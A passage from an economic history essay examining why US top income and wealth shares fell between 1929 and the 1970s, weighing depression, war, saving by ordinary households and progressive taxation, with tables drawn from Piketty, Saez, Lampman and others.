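The wages column ranks people by their wages, so its top 1 percent is not the same group as in the other two.

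The table omits an earlier, temporary fall. The top 1 percent's income share dropped from 18.6 percent in 1916 to 14.5 percent in 1920, then climbed to 19.6 percent by 1928. Piketty and Saez think it conceivable that some of the rich found temporary ways to avoid a tax whose top rate had risen above 60 percent in under two years, so part of the fall may have been only in reported income.

The later fall lasted, but its timing depends on whether capital gains are counted. Without them, the top 1 percent's share of income fell by about 10.5 percentage points between 1929 and 1978. The largest drop was 4.3 points between 1939 and 1945, compared with 2.9 points by 1932. With gains included, the share fell by 13.5 points, and the largest drop was 7 points by 1932, compared with only 3.6 during the war. Both measures are valid, but 1929 was an exceptional year for selling shares at a profit, so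 measuring from that year with gains included makes the Depression's part in the fall look large.

The top tenth's share of income, excluding capital gains, rose during the Depression, from 43.8 percent in 1929 to 46.3 percent in 1932, because salaries held up better than prices and profits, and the families just below the top 1 percent lived mainly on salaries. The share was still 44.4 percent in 1940, but it fell to 31.6 percent by 1944 and stayed around 32 percent for most of the next three decades.

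### Capital income and pay

The fall in income shares at the very top was mainly a fall in capital income. In 1929, the richest 0.01 percent got 71 percent of their income, excluding capital gains, from dividends, interest and rent, and only 9 percent from wages. Families between the 90th and 95th percentiles got 60 percent from wages. When the IRS published the occupations of taxpayers in 1916, most of those with the very highest incomes described themselves as capitalists, meaning investors and speculators. Capital income made up about 55 percent of the income of the top 0.5 percent in the 1920s and 35 percent in the 1950s and 1960s.

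The share of capital income going to the people at the top fell. Capital income as a whole was about 20 percent of all personal income in both the 1920s and the 1990s. Estate records also show a relative decline at the top. The largest 0.01 percent of estates averaged about $80 million in both 1916 and 1997, after adjusting for prices, although output per person had grown three and a half times.

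Top wage shares followed a different course, staying flat from 1927 to 1940, even through the Depression. Between 1940 and 1945, while the government controlled wages, the share of all wages going to the top 1 percent of earners fell by more than 30 percent. A second, slower decline followed the war. The share of the top 0.1 percent fell from 1.6 percent in 1950 to 1.1 percent in 1964, while the groups just below the top 1 percent were already recovering.

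The income series also leaves out the profits that companies keep instead of paying out as dividends. During the war, company profits surged but dividends stagnated, because the tax on profits rose from less than 20 percent to more than 50 percent and companies retained much more of what was left. The extra tax was a real loss to shareholders, but they still owned the retained profits through their companies. Part of the wartime fall in top incomes therefore reflects profits that stayed inside firms, which may be one reason the top 1 percent's share of wealth fell so much less than its share of income in those years.

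### The case for a smaller wartime fall

In 2022, Geloso, Phillip Magness and two other economists published a revised income series for the years before 1960. They estimate lower top shares than Piketty and Saez do, a smaller wartime fall, and a larger role for the Depression in the levelling. Their argument concerns the years before 1944, when most people earned too little to file a tax return and researchers had to estimate the income of those who didn't file.

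One correction described earlier raises total income from 80 to 82.7 percent of a national accounts measure, which would lower the top 1 percent's share in 1940 from 15.7 to 15.2 percent. If the share for 1945, when most families filed, stays at 11.1 percent, the wartime fall shrinks from 4.7 to 4.1 percentage points. This change is too small by itself to shift the main fall from the war to the Depression.

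Another correction adds the state and local employees missing from the early federal returns. It presumably matters more for the top tenth than for the top 1 percent, since few teachers or city clerks were that rich.

The tax statistics also changed in the middle of the disputed years. Until 1943 the government classified returns by net income, after deductions, and from 1944 by gross income, before most deductions. Piketty and Saez wanted gross income throughout, so they added estimated deductions to the earlier figures. If their estimates were too high, they overstated the top shares before 1944 but not after, and some of the steepest part of the fall is an artefact.

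Saez and Zucman's 2020 paper is a reply to critics of the figures for recent decades, and it appeared before this revision. The best defence of a large wartime fall is in Piketty and Saez's original paper, which cites a separate study of executive pay. That study found that top managers' salaries stayed frozen in dollar terms from 1941 to 1945, while average wages rose quickly. This supports the fall in top wage shares, which does not depend on how researchers estimate deductions, but not the fall in capital income, which was the larger part of the wartime fall.

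### Where the series agree

In every series, top shares were high in the 1920s, much lower by 1945, and still low in the 1970s. In the wealth series, which break the top 1 percent into smaller groups, most of the decline came from the richest 0.1 percent. No series shows the steady decline that a slow change in technology or population might produce.

Estimates of the top 1 percent's wealth share at its low point range from about 19 to 23 percent, compared with nearly 37 percent in the estate series for 1929. Estimates for income differ mainly on the starting level. Geloso puts the top 1 percent's share in 1910 at 15.8 percent, two points below the estimate Piketty projected back from 1913 tax returns. Even from Geloso's figure, a drop to the 8.4 percent that Piketty and Saez find for 1960 would nearly halve the share. The timing is less certain than the size, since the Depression accounts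 for about a quarter to about half of the fall in the top 1 percent's income share after 1929, depending on whether gains from selling stock count as income.

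## How much of the fall was due to depression and war?

The top 1 percent's share of wealth fell most steeply in the early 1930s, and its share of income, excluding capital gains, fell most during the Second World War. Depression and war could have caused these falls directly, by cutting the value of what rich people owned, or indirectly, by making voters and politicians more willing to tax the rich heavily. The direct effect can be tested with asset prices, and both effects can be partly tested with evidence from countries that stayed out of the wars.

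### What the rich owned and what happened to its price

Lampman (1962), in *Determinants of Inequality of Wealth-Holding*, tried to explain the fall he had measured from estate tax tables. By his figures, the top 1 percent held about 46 percent of their assets in stocks and 16 percent in real estate in 1929, while everyone else held roughly 14 percent in stocks and 47 percent in real estate. Kopczuk and Saez found that the very largest fortunes were almost two thirds stocks and less than a tenth real estate.

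Lampman's price indexes, with 1922 as 100, show how prices then changed. The last column gives the percentage of each asset that the top 1 percent owned in 1939.

| | 1929 | 1939 | 1949 | Top 1 percent's holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 309 | 143 | 181 | 69 |
| Corporate bonds | 104 | 134 | 106 | 76 |
| Buildings | 114 | 112 | 232 | 14 |
| Land | 61 | 46 | 91 | 14 |

Over the twenty years, stock prices fell by about two fifths while building prices doubled. The building figures come from construction costs and the land figures from farm prices, so they are only rough guides to what a family's house was worth.

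The fall began with the stock market crash. After adjusting for prices, the stocks that American households owned lost 70 percent of their value between 1929 and 1933. Most people lost something, because houses and farms became cheaper too. Lampman calculated that changes in asset prices alone would have cut the average estate in the top 1 percent by 44 percent in those four years, and the average adult's by 33 percent. Those losses would have lowered the top 1 percent's share of wealth from 38 percent to about 32 percent. He measured 30 percent for 1933, so falling asset prices can account for most of the early drop.

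The war hurt the rich more slowly. Consumer prices rose by 28 percent between 1940 and 1945, while the government was controlling many of them, and by another 34 percent in the next three years. Inflation hurts bondholders because a bond pays a fixed number of dollars. From 1942, the Federal Reserve held the yield on long-term government bonds at or below 2.5 percent. Someone who bought such a bond that year and reinvested the interest had 16 percent more dollars by 1948, but prices had risen by 48 percent. Her savings bought about a fifth less, even before income tax.

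Stocks usually protect better against inflation, but they did not in the 1940s. Price controls limited what companies could charge, and the wartime tax on profits took much of what they earned. Kopczuk and Saez calculate that the real value of stocks per adult rose by less than 4 percent from 1941 to 1949, while average net worth rose by about 23 percent. They see this as the reason the top share kept falling.

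Inflation also helps debtors, who repay in dollars that are worth less, but Lampman found that this moved little wealth from rich lenders to families with mortgages. Top wealth-holders owed 9 percent of the value of their assets and everyone else owed 12 percent, a gap too small to matter much.

### Lampman's decomposition, 1929 to 1949

Lampman estimated how much of the fall these price changes explained. He took what people owned in 1922, applied each asset's later price change, and calculated what share the top 1 percent of adults would have had if nobody had saved anything or changed their investments. He then added other influences one at a time. The shares below are of total assets, without subtracting debts, and all the calculated lines start from the 32 percent he measured for 1922.

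| Top 1 percent's share, percent | 1929 | 1939 | 1945 | 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 38 | 33 | 26 | 22 |
| Price changes only | 40 | 37 | 36 | 33 |
| Prices and changing portfolios | 37 | 36 | 35 | 33 |
| Prices, portfolios and saving | 38 | 36 | 30 | 27 |

The measured share fell by 16 points. Price changes alone would have lowered it by 7, from 40 to 33 percent. When Lampman allows for changes in rich people's portfolios, the price effect is only 4 points, from 37 to 33. During the 1920s boom, the top group had moved some of its money out of the assets whose prices swung most, so it had less to lose afterwards. Either way, prices explain less than half of the fall over the full twenty years, though they explain most of it up to 1933.

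Price changes explain even less of the fall when it is measured from before the stock market boom. Between 1922 and 1949 the top share fell by 10 points, from 32 to 22 percent, while price changes alone would have raised it by one point. By 1953, when stocks had recovered, they would have raised it by six points. Lampman concluded that prices explain when the top share turned up or down but not why it ended so much lower.

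He called the method gross in its crudity. It assumes that nobody died or joined the rich after 1922, and it applies the same price change to every stockholder. An investor whose money was in a company that went bankrupt in 1931 is therefore counted as having lost only what the average investor lost.

### Saving, in war and depression

Even if prices don't change, a group keeps its share of wealth only if it does the same share of the country's saving. If the top 1 percent owns 38 of 100 units of wealth, and does only 10 percent of the saving while the country saves another 50 units, it ends up with 43 of 150 units, or 29 percent.

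No records of saving by wealth existed for most of the period, so Lampman guessed that the top group did 44 percent of all personal saving in the 1920s and 10 percent from 1930 to 1949. Under this assumption, the calculated share falls from 38 to 27 percent, and the drop in saving explains about 7 of the 16 points.

Lampman admitted that he had leaned towards the largest plausible drop. His assumption about saving looks wrong for the 1930s. His own estimates imply that the 1 percent with the highest incomes, who were not quite the same people as the wealthiest, did 115 percent of all saving in that decade. That is possible because the rest of the country spent more than it earned in the worst years. But the mistake matters little, because Americans saved so little in the 1930s that the assumption lowers the top share by only about one percentage point by 1939.

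Nearly all of the effect comes after 1939, when the assumption fits much better. Personal saving rose from $8.5 billion in 1940 to $39.3 billion in 1944, as people had jobs again and fewer goods to buy. The saving of the top 1 percent of income recipients stayed at a little over $3 billion, by Lampman's estimate, so their share of the total fell from 38 percent to 8 percent. Much of the new saving went into federal bonds. Household holdings of these bonds rose from $8.9 billion in 1939 to $62.4 billion in 1945, while the top 1 percent's share of them fell from about nine tenths to about a third.

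So the war reduced the top share partly by making other people richer, whereas the phrase "capital shock" suggests the destruction of fortunes.

### Wealth moved within families

About 5 of the 16 points remain unexplained after accounting for prices, portfolios and saving. Lampman attributed a similar remainder to transfers of wealth through more gifts to wives and children, more life insurance, and more couples living in states where either spouse's earnings legally belong to both. He estimated this effect only for 1922 to 1953, when the remainder was 3 points. Wives rose from 8.5 percent of top wealth-holders in 1922 to 18 percent in 1953. The top group would have needed another $36 billion in 1953 to hold a share 3 points higher, and he estimated that splitting fortunes with wives could account for about $24.5 billion of that.

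Such gifts leave the family as rich as before, so if Lampman is right, we can infer little from this part of the fall about how concentrated economic power was. His figures for families support his view. The share of the top 2 percent of families fell only 4 points from 1922 to 1953, from 33 to 29 percent, while the share of the top 1 percent of adults fell 7 points.

About 3 points of the remainder had already appeared by 1939, and Lampman suspected that families had begun passing on wealth earlier. Estate tax rates rose steeply in those years, which gave them a reason to. But Kopczuk and Saez point out that Congress introduced a gift tax in 1932, so a man who gave half his fortune to his wife would have faced a large tax bill. They think the share of women among the rich rose in the 1930s mainly because rich men had owned more stock than rich women in the late 1920s and so lost more in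 the crash. If they are right, some of the fall that Lampman attributed to gifts was caused by the stock market, and his figure for price changes is too low.

The adult population grew older between 1922 and 1953, which tended to raise the top share because old people own more than young ones. Lampman estimated that ageing alone would have raised the share from 32 to about 35 percent, so other factors must have lowered it by more than the measured fall.

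### Shocks first, then no recovery

Piketty and Saez used the idea of a shock to explain the whole mid-century levelling. They argue that depression and war cut the largest fortunes and the income from them, and that something then stopped those fortunes from growing back.

They were arguing partly against the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed in 1955 that inequality rises when a country industrialises and falls as more workers move into productive industries. That process should be smooth and take decades. But the top 1 percent's share of income dropped during the First World War, the slump from 1929 to 1932, the recession of 1936 to 1938 and the Second World War, and rose between these periods. The richest 0.01 percent received about 400 times the average income in 1915 and about 50 times in 1970.

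The timing is good evidence that shocks mattered, but it also shows that shocks alone can't explain the fall. The top 1 percent's share of income, excluding capital gains, recovered from the First World War within a decade. It also recovered from the worst of the Depression, reaching 17.6 percent in 1936, less than a percentage point below its 1929 level. The next recession then reduced it to 14.7 percent in 1938. The share did not recover after 1945, and by 1960 it was lower still.

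Wealth presents the same puzzle. If falling stock prices cut the top share in the 1930s, rising ones should have raised it in the 1950s. Stocks grew from about 12 percent of household net worth in 1949 to almost 30 percent in 1965, yet the top 1 percent's share of wealth rose by only two or three percentage points. Piketty and Saez think progressive taxes are the most likely reason, because taxing income from capital leaves its owners less to reinvest each year, though they say they can't prove it. Depression and war are a fairly secure explanation for the fall in the top share, but they can't explain why it stayed low for thirty years unless fortunes need that long to regrow even without taxes.

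### War as a reason to tax the rich

Even if taxes kept the fortunes small, war may be the deeper cause, because governments might not have passed those taxes in peacetime. Scheve and Stasavage (2010) make this argument in *The Conscription of Wealth*. A mass army takes mostly young men who own little property. Once the state has conscripted their labour, it is hard to reject the demand that it conscript wealth too, especially when some businesses are profiting from the war. Political scientists had usually attributed these taxes to the spread of voting rights, reasoning that poor voters will tax the rich as soon as they can.

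Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, used two centuries of inheritance tax rates to test whether wider voting rights or mass mobilisation for war raised taxes on the rich. They compared changes in rates in countries that went through one of these events with changes over the same years in countries that did not. They found little evidence that wider voting rights raised the rates and very strong evidence that mass mobilisation did. In their later book, as EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich* describes it, they add that the argument for taxing the rich weakened as memories of the wars faded, which would help to explain why top rates fell late in the twentieth century.

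This kind of comparison removes whatever affected all the countries at once, but not other things that happen only to countries at war, such as large debts that someone has to pay. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, argue that the rich also press harder for low taxes in wartime, because they expect to lose property, and that they often succeed. In their data on up to 18 countries, mass warfare raised the tax burden of the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. If they are right, the crash may have made wartime taxes easier to pass in the United States by weakening the people most likely to resist them. This is a guess, because we can't observe what would have happened in the 1940s without the Depression.

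American tax history partly fits the argument. The income tax came in peacetime, in 1913, but it took only a few percent from the richest until the First World War drove the top rate to 77 percent. The 1930s fit much worse, because Congress raised the top rate of estate tax from 20 to 70 percent between 1932 and 1936, when the country was at peace and had a tiny army. Roosevelt defended the increases largely by arguing that concentrated wealth was dangerous in itself. Congress also passed the Wagner Act and the Social Security Act in 1935. The United States therefore didn't need a war to tax large fortunes heavily or strengthen unions, though it had just been through the worst depression in its history.

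### Does levelling require violence?

The historian Walter Scheidel goes much further in *The Great Leveler*, arguing that for thousands of years only four kinds of violent event have greatly reduced inequality: mass-mobilisation war, revolution, state collapse and plague. The Black Death killed perhaps a third of the population, which made labour scarce and raised wages. Scheidel told Stanford, his own university, that the Second World War reduced inequality in the United States through large tax increases and government control of the economy, which helped workers at the expense of the top 1 percent. The book does allow for "the rarest of exceptions" (quoted in Eaton 2017, *Is catastrophe the only cure for inequality?*).

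American incomes fit this account fairly well, since the biggest drop in the top share, excluding capital gains, came during the war. American wealth does not fit it, because the top share fell fastest just after 1929, when the country was at peace, and a stock market crash is not one of Scheidel's four causes. If the Depression counts as a violent shock, the claim becomes only that large changes follow large disruptions, and it no longer helps answer whether a peaceful country can reduce inequality. In a review of the book for the London School of Economics, Iacono asked scholars to look for other, peaceful ways to reduce inequality.

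The best evidence that wealth concentration can fall without war comes from abroad. Waldenström (2021), in *Wealth and History*, compares France, Germany, Spain, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. In all six, the top 1 percent's share of wealth was very high before the First World War and then fell for decades. In the European countries it fell from 50–70 percent around 1910 to 20–30 percent in the 1970s. Sweden and Spain fought in neither world war, but their top shares fell similarly. Waldenström concludes that, except perhaps in France and Germany, wars and progressive taxes mattered less than the growth of ordinary households' wealth, mainly in homes and pensions.

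Neither neutral country is a perfect comparison. Spain had a civil war from 1936 to 1939, and its series has no estimates between 1958 and 1984. Sweden called up a large army to guard its borders in the Second World War and raised taxes to pay for it. It also had a financial crisis in 1932, when Ivar Kreuger's match and lending business collapsed. Sweden is still a serious problem for Scheidel's argument because it shows that wealth can become less concentrated in a country that doesn't fight, though it can't show what would have happened without a depression or without wartime taxes.

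Waldenström also doubts that the wars did as much lasting damage to wealth in Europe as economists had thought. Piketty and Zucman estimated British private wealth before 1914 at about 700 percent of national income, but the economist Jakob Madsen's revised estimate is about 450 percent. In the older series, the ratio fell by 323 percentage points between 1913 and 1920. Madsen noticed that this series switches to a different source in 1920, so part of the apparent wartime collapse was probably due to the change in records. The ratio of wealth to income never collapsed in this way in the United States, where no cities were bombed.

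### Did the rich lose, or did everyone else gain?

Waldenström's *Position Paper on Wealth inequality and inheritance taxation* (2025), written for the Dutch parliament, describes the levelling as mostly "lifting the bottom". According to the Independent Institute's review of his 2024 book, wealth per adult across the six countries grew by 2.2 percent a year among the bottom 90 percent and by 0.2 percent among the top 1 percent from 1910 to 1950. At those rates, it more than doubled over the forty years for the bottom 90 percent and rose by about 8 percent for the top 1 percent.

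By these numbers, the rich did not become poorer. But their wealth could also have barely grown for forty years because wars and a depression kept wiping out their gains. Whether shocks or saving caused the fall in concentration depends on how fast large fortunes would have grown in a quieter half-century, which we can't learn from the growth rates.

Lampman's figures for the United States are average assets per adult, which I have converted to 1949 dollars using Piketty and Saez's price index.

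| | 1922 | 1929 | 1939 | 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 percent | 246,000 | 368,000 | 280,000 | 216,000 |
| Other 99 percent | 5,200 | 6,100 | 5,800 | 7,500 |

From 1929 to 1949, the rich lost about 41 percent of their wealth, while everyone else's wealth grew by about 23 percent. If everyone else's wealth had not changed, the losses at the top would have lowered the top share from 38 to 26 percent. If the wealth of the rich had not changed, everyone else's gains would have lowered it only to 33 percent. Measured from 1929, then, American wealth concentration fell mainly because the rich lost money.

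Counting from 1922 reverses the answer, because the top 1 percent lost only 12 percent of its wealth over the longer period while the rest gained 45 percent. On their own, losses at the top would have lowered its share from 32 to about 29 percent, and gains elsewhere would have lowered it to 25. The figures from 1922 are probably the better guide to the long-run change, because 1929 was not a normal year. The rich had made large paper gains in the 1920s, which they then lost. The figures from 1922 also overstate the top's losses, because some of the wealth had only moved to wives and children.

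Waldenström's explanation cannot account for the 1930s, when the bottom 99 percent ended the decade slightly poorer and the top share fell because the rich had lost more. It fits the 1940s well, when the average assets of the bottom 99 percent grew by 29 percent. But the war caused much of that growth by bringing full employment and leaving people with little to buy, so wartime shocks and saving by ordinary households are hard to treat as rival explanations for that decade.

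## What did progressive income and estate taxes do?

Depression and war explain why top wealth shares fell, but not why they stayed low for the next thirty years. The leading explanation is that progressive taxes kept large fortunes from growing back. The strength of that explanation depends on how much tax the rich actually paid, which was well below what the published rates would imply.

### The rates on paper

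The income tax rates below are IRS figures, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes in FRED's *U.S Individual Income Tax*. The estate tax figures come from Jacobson and colleagues.

| Year | Top income tax rate, percent | Top estate tax rate, percent | Top estate rate applies above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 7 | – | – |
| 1916 | 15 | 10 | $5 million |
| 1918 | 77 | 25 | $10 million |
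| 1925 | 25 | 40 | $10 million |
| 1928 | 25 | 20 | $10 million |
| 1932 | 63 | 45 | $10 million |
| 1936 | 79 | 70 | $50 million |
| 1944 | 94 | 77 | $10 million |
| 1955 | 91 | 77 | $10 million |
| 1965 | 70 | 77 | $10 million |
| 1980 | 70 | 70 | $5 million |

The First World War turned the income tax from a token tax into a heavy one. Federal revenue rose from $512.7 million in the fiscal year 1916 to $5.4 billion in 1920, according to Tax Notes. Leaders of both parties agreed that the rates were too high to last. Even President Wilson, who had introduced them, wondered whether they could "in peace times be effectively productive of revenue". Congress cut the top income tax rate to 25 percent by 1925 but raised it to 63 percent in 1932 and 79 percent in 1936. The top rate then stayed at 70 percent or more until 1981.

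Companies paid a separate tax on their profits. It was low before 1940, except during the First World War, then rose above 50 percent during the Second and stayed high. Unless a company can pass this tax on to its customers or workers, its shareholders bear it, even if they never receive a dividend. Since the rich owned most of the stock, the profits tax probably fell more heavily on them than its flat rate suggests.

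### How few people the top rates reached

Carasso and Steuerle's *A Brief History of the Top Tax Rate* notes that the 7 percent rate in 1913 applied only to income above $500,000. In 1935, Congress enacted a 79 percent rate on income above $5 million, and according to The Saturday Evening Post (2011), only John D. Rockefeller had that much income. EBSCO's *Revenue Acts* reports that after that law, 95 percent of families still paid no federal income tax, while the richest 1 percent of taxpayers paid an average of 16.4 percent of their income.

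The war brought most workers into the income tax and lowered the threshold for the top rate to $200,000, but few people earned that much either. *Income Tax Paid at Each Tax Rate, 1958–2009* (Baneman and Nunns 2012) found that in 1963 only 501 of 64 million tax returns had any income in the 91 percent bracket. That bracket raised $62 million, about 0.1 percent of all income tax.

Opponents of high rates sometimes use such figures to argue that the old rates hardly mattered. *Historical Tax Rates* (2012), a partisan analysis by the Joint Economic Committee's Republican staff, calculates that taxpayers with $200,000 or more had only 1 percent of all reported income in each year from 1945 to 1963. It concludes that a rate above 90 percent applied to 1 percent of income. Even that share is too high, because most of these taxpayers' income fell into lower brackets or was taxed at special rates.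 If the 91 percent bracket raised $62 million, it contained only about $68 million of income, a small part of what they reported.

But the argument shows only that the 91 percent bracket raised little money. From 1954 to 1963, 19 of the income tax's 24 brackets had rates above 35 percent. Baneman and Nunns calculate that income in brackets above 35 percent was taxed at 48.8 percent on average in the years before 1982. A tax on a few hundred families can also greatly affect wealth concentration, because most of the fall in the top 1 percent's share of wealth took place among the richest 0.1 percent.

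### What a yearly tax does to a fortune

A tax on wages reduces a worker's take-home pay each year. A tax on income from wealth also reduces the owner's future income, because money paid in tax can't earn a return in later years. Piketty and Saez base their explanation on this cumulative effect.

Suppose a fortune earns 5 percent a year, its owner spends 1 percent of it, and national wealth grows by 3 percent. Without taxes, the fortune grows by 4 percent a year. Relative to national wealth, its size after 30 years is

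(1.04 / 1.03)^30 = 1.34 times what it was at the start.

A 25 percent tax on the return leaves 3.75 percent, or 2.75 percent after spending, so the fortune grows more slowly than national wealth. The table gives the results for heavier taxes. The last column assumes that the owner dies after 30 years and the estate tax takes 30 percent.

| Tax on the 5 percent return | Yearly growth, percent | Relative size after 30 years | After estate tax |
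|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 1.34 | 0.94 |
| 25 percent | 2.75 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| 90 percent, on half the return | 1.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 90 percent, on all of it | −0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

In this example, an estate tax that takes 30 percent once in a generation has the same effect on the fortune as a 25 percent annual tax on the return. If avoidance shields half of the return from tax, the fortune ends up about twice as large as it would if the whole return were taxed at 90 percent. Even then, it loses almost a third of its relative size before the estate tax.

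A fortune earning 5 percent a year just keeps pace with national wealth if the return is taxed at only 20 percent, because the remaining 4 percent covers 3 percent growth and 1 percent spending. This break-even tax rate depends heavily on the return, and at 7 percent a year it rises to 43 percent.

The same arithmetic helps show whether fortunes would have recovered from the Depression without taxes. In Piketty's simulations, taxes on capital income greatly lengthen the time owners need to rebuild a fortune after a shock. In this example, at a 5 percent return, a fortune that has lost half its relative size needs 72 years to regain it without any tax and 143 years with a 10 percent tax. With a tax of 20 percent or more, it never does. At a 7 percent return, it needs 24 years without tax and about 57 with a 25 percent tax. If returns were that high, untaxed fortunes could have recovered in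 the thirty years after the war, so taxes are a good explanation for why they didn't. If returns were only 5 percent, recovery would have been slow even without taxes, so taxes are less needed to explain it.

National wealth may also have grown faster than 3 percent a year. If ordinary families' home buying and pension saving had raised its growth to 4 percent, an untaxed fortune would only have kept pace. A 25 percent tax would then have cut the fortune's relative size to 0.70 in 30 years, instead of the 0.93 at 3 percent growth. Taxes on the rich and saving by everyone else therefore reinforce each other, and their separate effects are hard to measure from the top share alone.

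The example follows one fortune, but a top share covers whoever is richest at the time, so new fortunes can replace old ones. The top 0.1 percent owned 10.5 percent of all wealth in both 1945 and 1960. If the same people had stayed in the group, earning 5 percent with half of that return taxed at 90 percent, their share would have fallen to about 8.7 percent. Perhaps returns were above 5 percent in those years, when stock prices were rising, or taxes were lighter than assumed, or newly rich people replaced some of the group.

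### How owners kept income out of the top bracket

The most important way to avoid the top income tax rates was to leave profits in a company. Suppose a company earns $100, pays half of it in profits tax, and has an owner in the 91 percent bracket. If it pays out the other $50 as a dividend, she keeps $4.50. If it keeps the money and her shares rise by $50, she owes nothing until she sells them. The top rate on capital gains was 25 percent in the 1950s (Hungerford 2012, *Taxes and the Economy*, Congressional Research Service), so she would keep $37.50. If she holds the shares until she dies, nobody pays income tax on that gain, because her heirs owe tax only on gains made after they inherit. Kopczuk and Saez point out that this gives older owners a strong reason not to sell.

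Business owners could also choose between personal and corporate tax rates. Partners pay personal rates on their share of the profits, while an ordinary corporation pays the corporate rate, and the Concord Coalition's *Historical Tax Rates* notes that owners can pick whichever is lower. At mid-century rates, a partner in the top bracket kept $9 of each $100 of profit, while a corporation could keep about $50 to invest.

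The income of the very rich shifted towards capital gains. In Piketty and Saez's figures, gains from selling assets made up 8 percent of the income of the richest 0.01 percent in 1949, 24 percent in 1959 and 40 percent in 1969. Tax can't be the only reason, since stock prices rose over those years and gains had made up 23 percent in 1929, when the top income tax rate was 24 percent.

The rich could also avoid income tax by buying state and city bonds, whose interest is exempt from federal income tax. For someone in the 91 percent bracket, an exempt bond that pays 3 percent yields as much after tax as a taxable one that pays 33 percent. But exempt bonds are safe and have low yields. If someone invested an entire fortune in bonds paying 2.5 percent and spent 1 percent of it a year, it would shrink to 0.64 of its relative size in 30 years. The owner would pay no income tax but would still fall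 slightly further behind than someone who earned a 5 percent return and paid 90 percent tax on half of it.

Trusts let fortunes avoid the estate tax for a generation. According to Jacobson and colleagues, a rich man could leave money in a trust that paid its income to his children for life and then passed the principal to his grandchildren. His estate paid the tax, but his children's estates owed nothing on the trust, even though the children had lived on its income. Congress did not close this route until 1976. Suppose again that half the return is taxed at 90 percent, that the estate tax takes 30 percent, and that the founder dies after 30 years and his child after 60. After both deaths, the fortune is 0.24 of its original relative size without a trust and 0.34 with one.

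Owners could also give money away while they lived. Congress introduced a gift tax in 1924, repealed it in 1926 and brought it back in 1932, but its rates were lower than the estate tax's until 1976. From 1948, an estate could deduct whatever went to a surviving spouse, up to half its value, which postponed the tax on that share until the spouse died.

### What the rich actually paid

Hungerford calculates that in 1945, when the top rate was 94 percent, the richest 0.01 percent of taxpayers paid on average about 60 percent of their income in federal income tax, and the richest 0.1 percent paid 55 percent. By 1990, both averages had fallen to 24.2 percent. The law also capped the tax as a share of a person's income, at 90 percent in 1944 and 1945, 77 percent in 1948 and 1949, and 87 percent from 1954 to 1963, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Historical Income Tax Rates & Brackets*.

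These averages are shares of reported income, which excludes unrealised gains and exempt interest, so the rich paid a smaller share of everything they gained. But the averages also leave out the tax on company profits, which reduced both dividends and the value of shares. Fact/Myth's *The Top Income Tax Bracket Used to Be 90% or More* cites a broader estimate by other researchers that the top 1 percent paid 42 percent of their income in federal, state and local taxes in the 1950s. That figure includes taxes on wages and spending, and the site is a secondary source, so the estimate is only a rough guide to how heavily the returns on a fortune were taxed.

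By the arithmetic above, a 42 percent rate is twice what it takes to stop a fortune from growing faster than national wealth at a 5 percent return, and almost exactly enough at 7 percent. Mid-century taxes therefore did not need to take anything like 91 percent to hold large fortunes back. The 16.4 percent that the richest taxpayers paid on average after the 1935 law would have been too little at either return, though people with the very largest incomes paid more.

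The effective rate of the estate tax was also far below 77 percent. Jacobson and colleagues estimate that, in 2004 dollars, taxable estates were worth a combined $20–40 billion a year between 1917 and 1950, while the tax on them rose from less than $1 billion in 1917 to more than $4 billion in 1950. The average rate in 1950 was therefore between a tenth and about a fifth. Most of these estates were much smaller than $10 million, and the largest presumably paid a higher rate. In most years the tax applied to less than 2 percent of adults who died, but that share rose to nearly 8 percent by 1976, as prices rose while the exemption stayed at its 1942 level of $60,000.

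### Evidence that taxes kept fortunes small

Nobody has shown directly that taxes held down the top share of wealth. Kopczuk and Saez offered the idea "tentatively" in a 2003 draft, and in their published summary they say only that progressive taxes are "perhaps" among the most plausible explanations. Piketty and Saez say testing it properly would require knowing how much the rich saved after 1945 and how their saving changed.

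The best evidence that progressive taxes held down wealth concentration is that the top 1 percent's share of wealth barely recovered when stock prices did. By the 1960s rich people's portfolios looked much as they had in the late 1920s, so something other than a change in what they owned had stopped them from benefiting as they had before. Kopczuk and Saez also suggest that stock ownership had spread to more people, but their main evidence, the growth of mutual funds and retirement accounts, comes from after 1986, so it can't explain the 1950s and 1960s.

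The pattern within the top 1 percent also fits a tax explanation, because the richest 0.1 percent faced the steepest rates and their share of wealth fell most. But they also held more of their wealth in stocks than the rest of the top 1 percent, so low stock prices would have produced the same pattern.

If taxes lowered the top wealth share, they could also have made the country poorer, because the rich might have invested less without anyone else making up the difference. Kopczuk and Saez see no sign of this. Average wealth per adult hardly grew between 1916 and the Second World War, then grew steadily until the late 1960s, when tax rates were near their highest. In the standard model that Piketty uses, in which families plan for all their descendants, a tax on capital income above a high threshold eventually eliminates every large fortune without reducing the total capital stock, because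 other people save more. The model is a simplification, and growth after the war had many other causes.

### High tax rates and high pay

Taxes may also have limited top managers' pre-tax pay. In *Optimal Taxation of Top Labor Incomes*, Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva (2014) distinguish three ways a high earner can respond to a lower top rate. She may work more, which adds to the economy. She may avoid less tax, so income she already had appears on her tax return. Or she may bargain harder for pay, which takes money from shareholders or other workers and produces nothing.

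Bargaining takes effort and can make enemies, so a manager has less reason to push for a raise when she keeps less of it. At a tax rate of 91 percent, she keeps $90,000 of an extra $1 million in pay. At 28 percent she keeps $720,000, eight times as much. The raise costs the company the same in both cases.

Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva report in a 2011 working paper that, across 18 rich countries since 1960, the top 1 percent received a larger share of income where top tax rates were lower. Economic growth shows no such relationship with top tax rates, which suggests that the extra income at the top did not come from extra work. When top rates were low, American chief executives also received more "pay for luck", which is pay that rises when their company does well for reasons outside their control. Across countries, chief executives earned more where tax rates were lower, even when their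 companies were similar and performed similarly, and this relationship was stronger in badly governed firms.

The Cato Institute, which favours low taxes, objects that Germany and Japan had already cut their top rates to 50–53 percent in the 1950s, decades before the United States and Britain. A comparison of cuts since 1960 therefore shows little change in these two countries, although their rates were low throughout. This weakens the claim that tax cuts don't raise growth. It weakens the findings on executive pay less, though Cato disputes those too.

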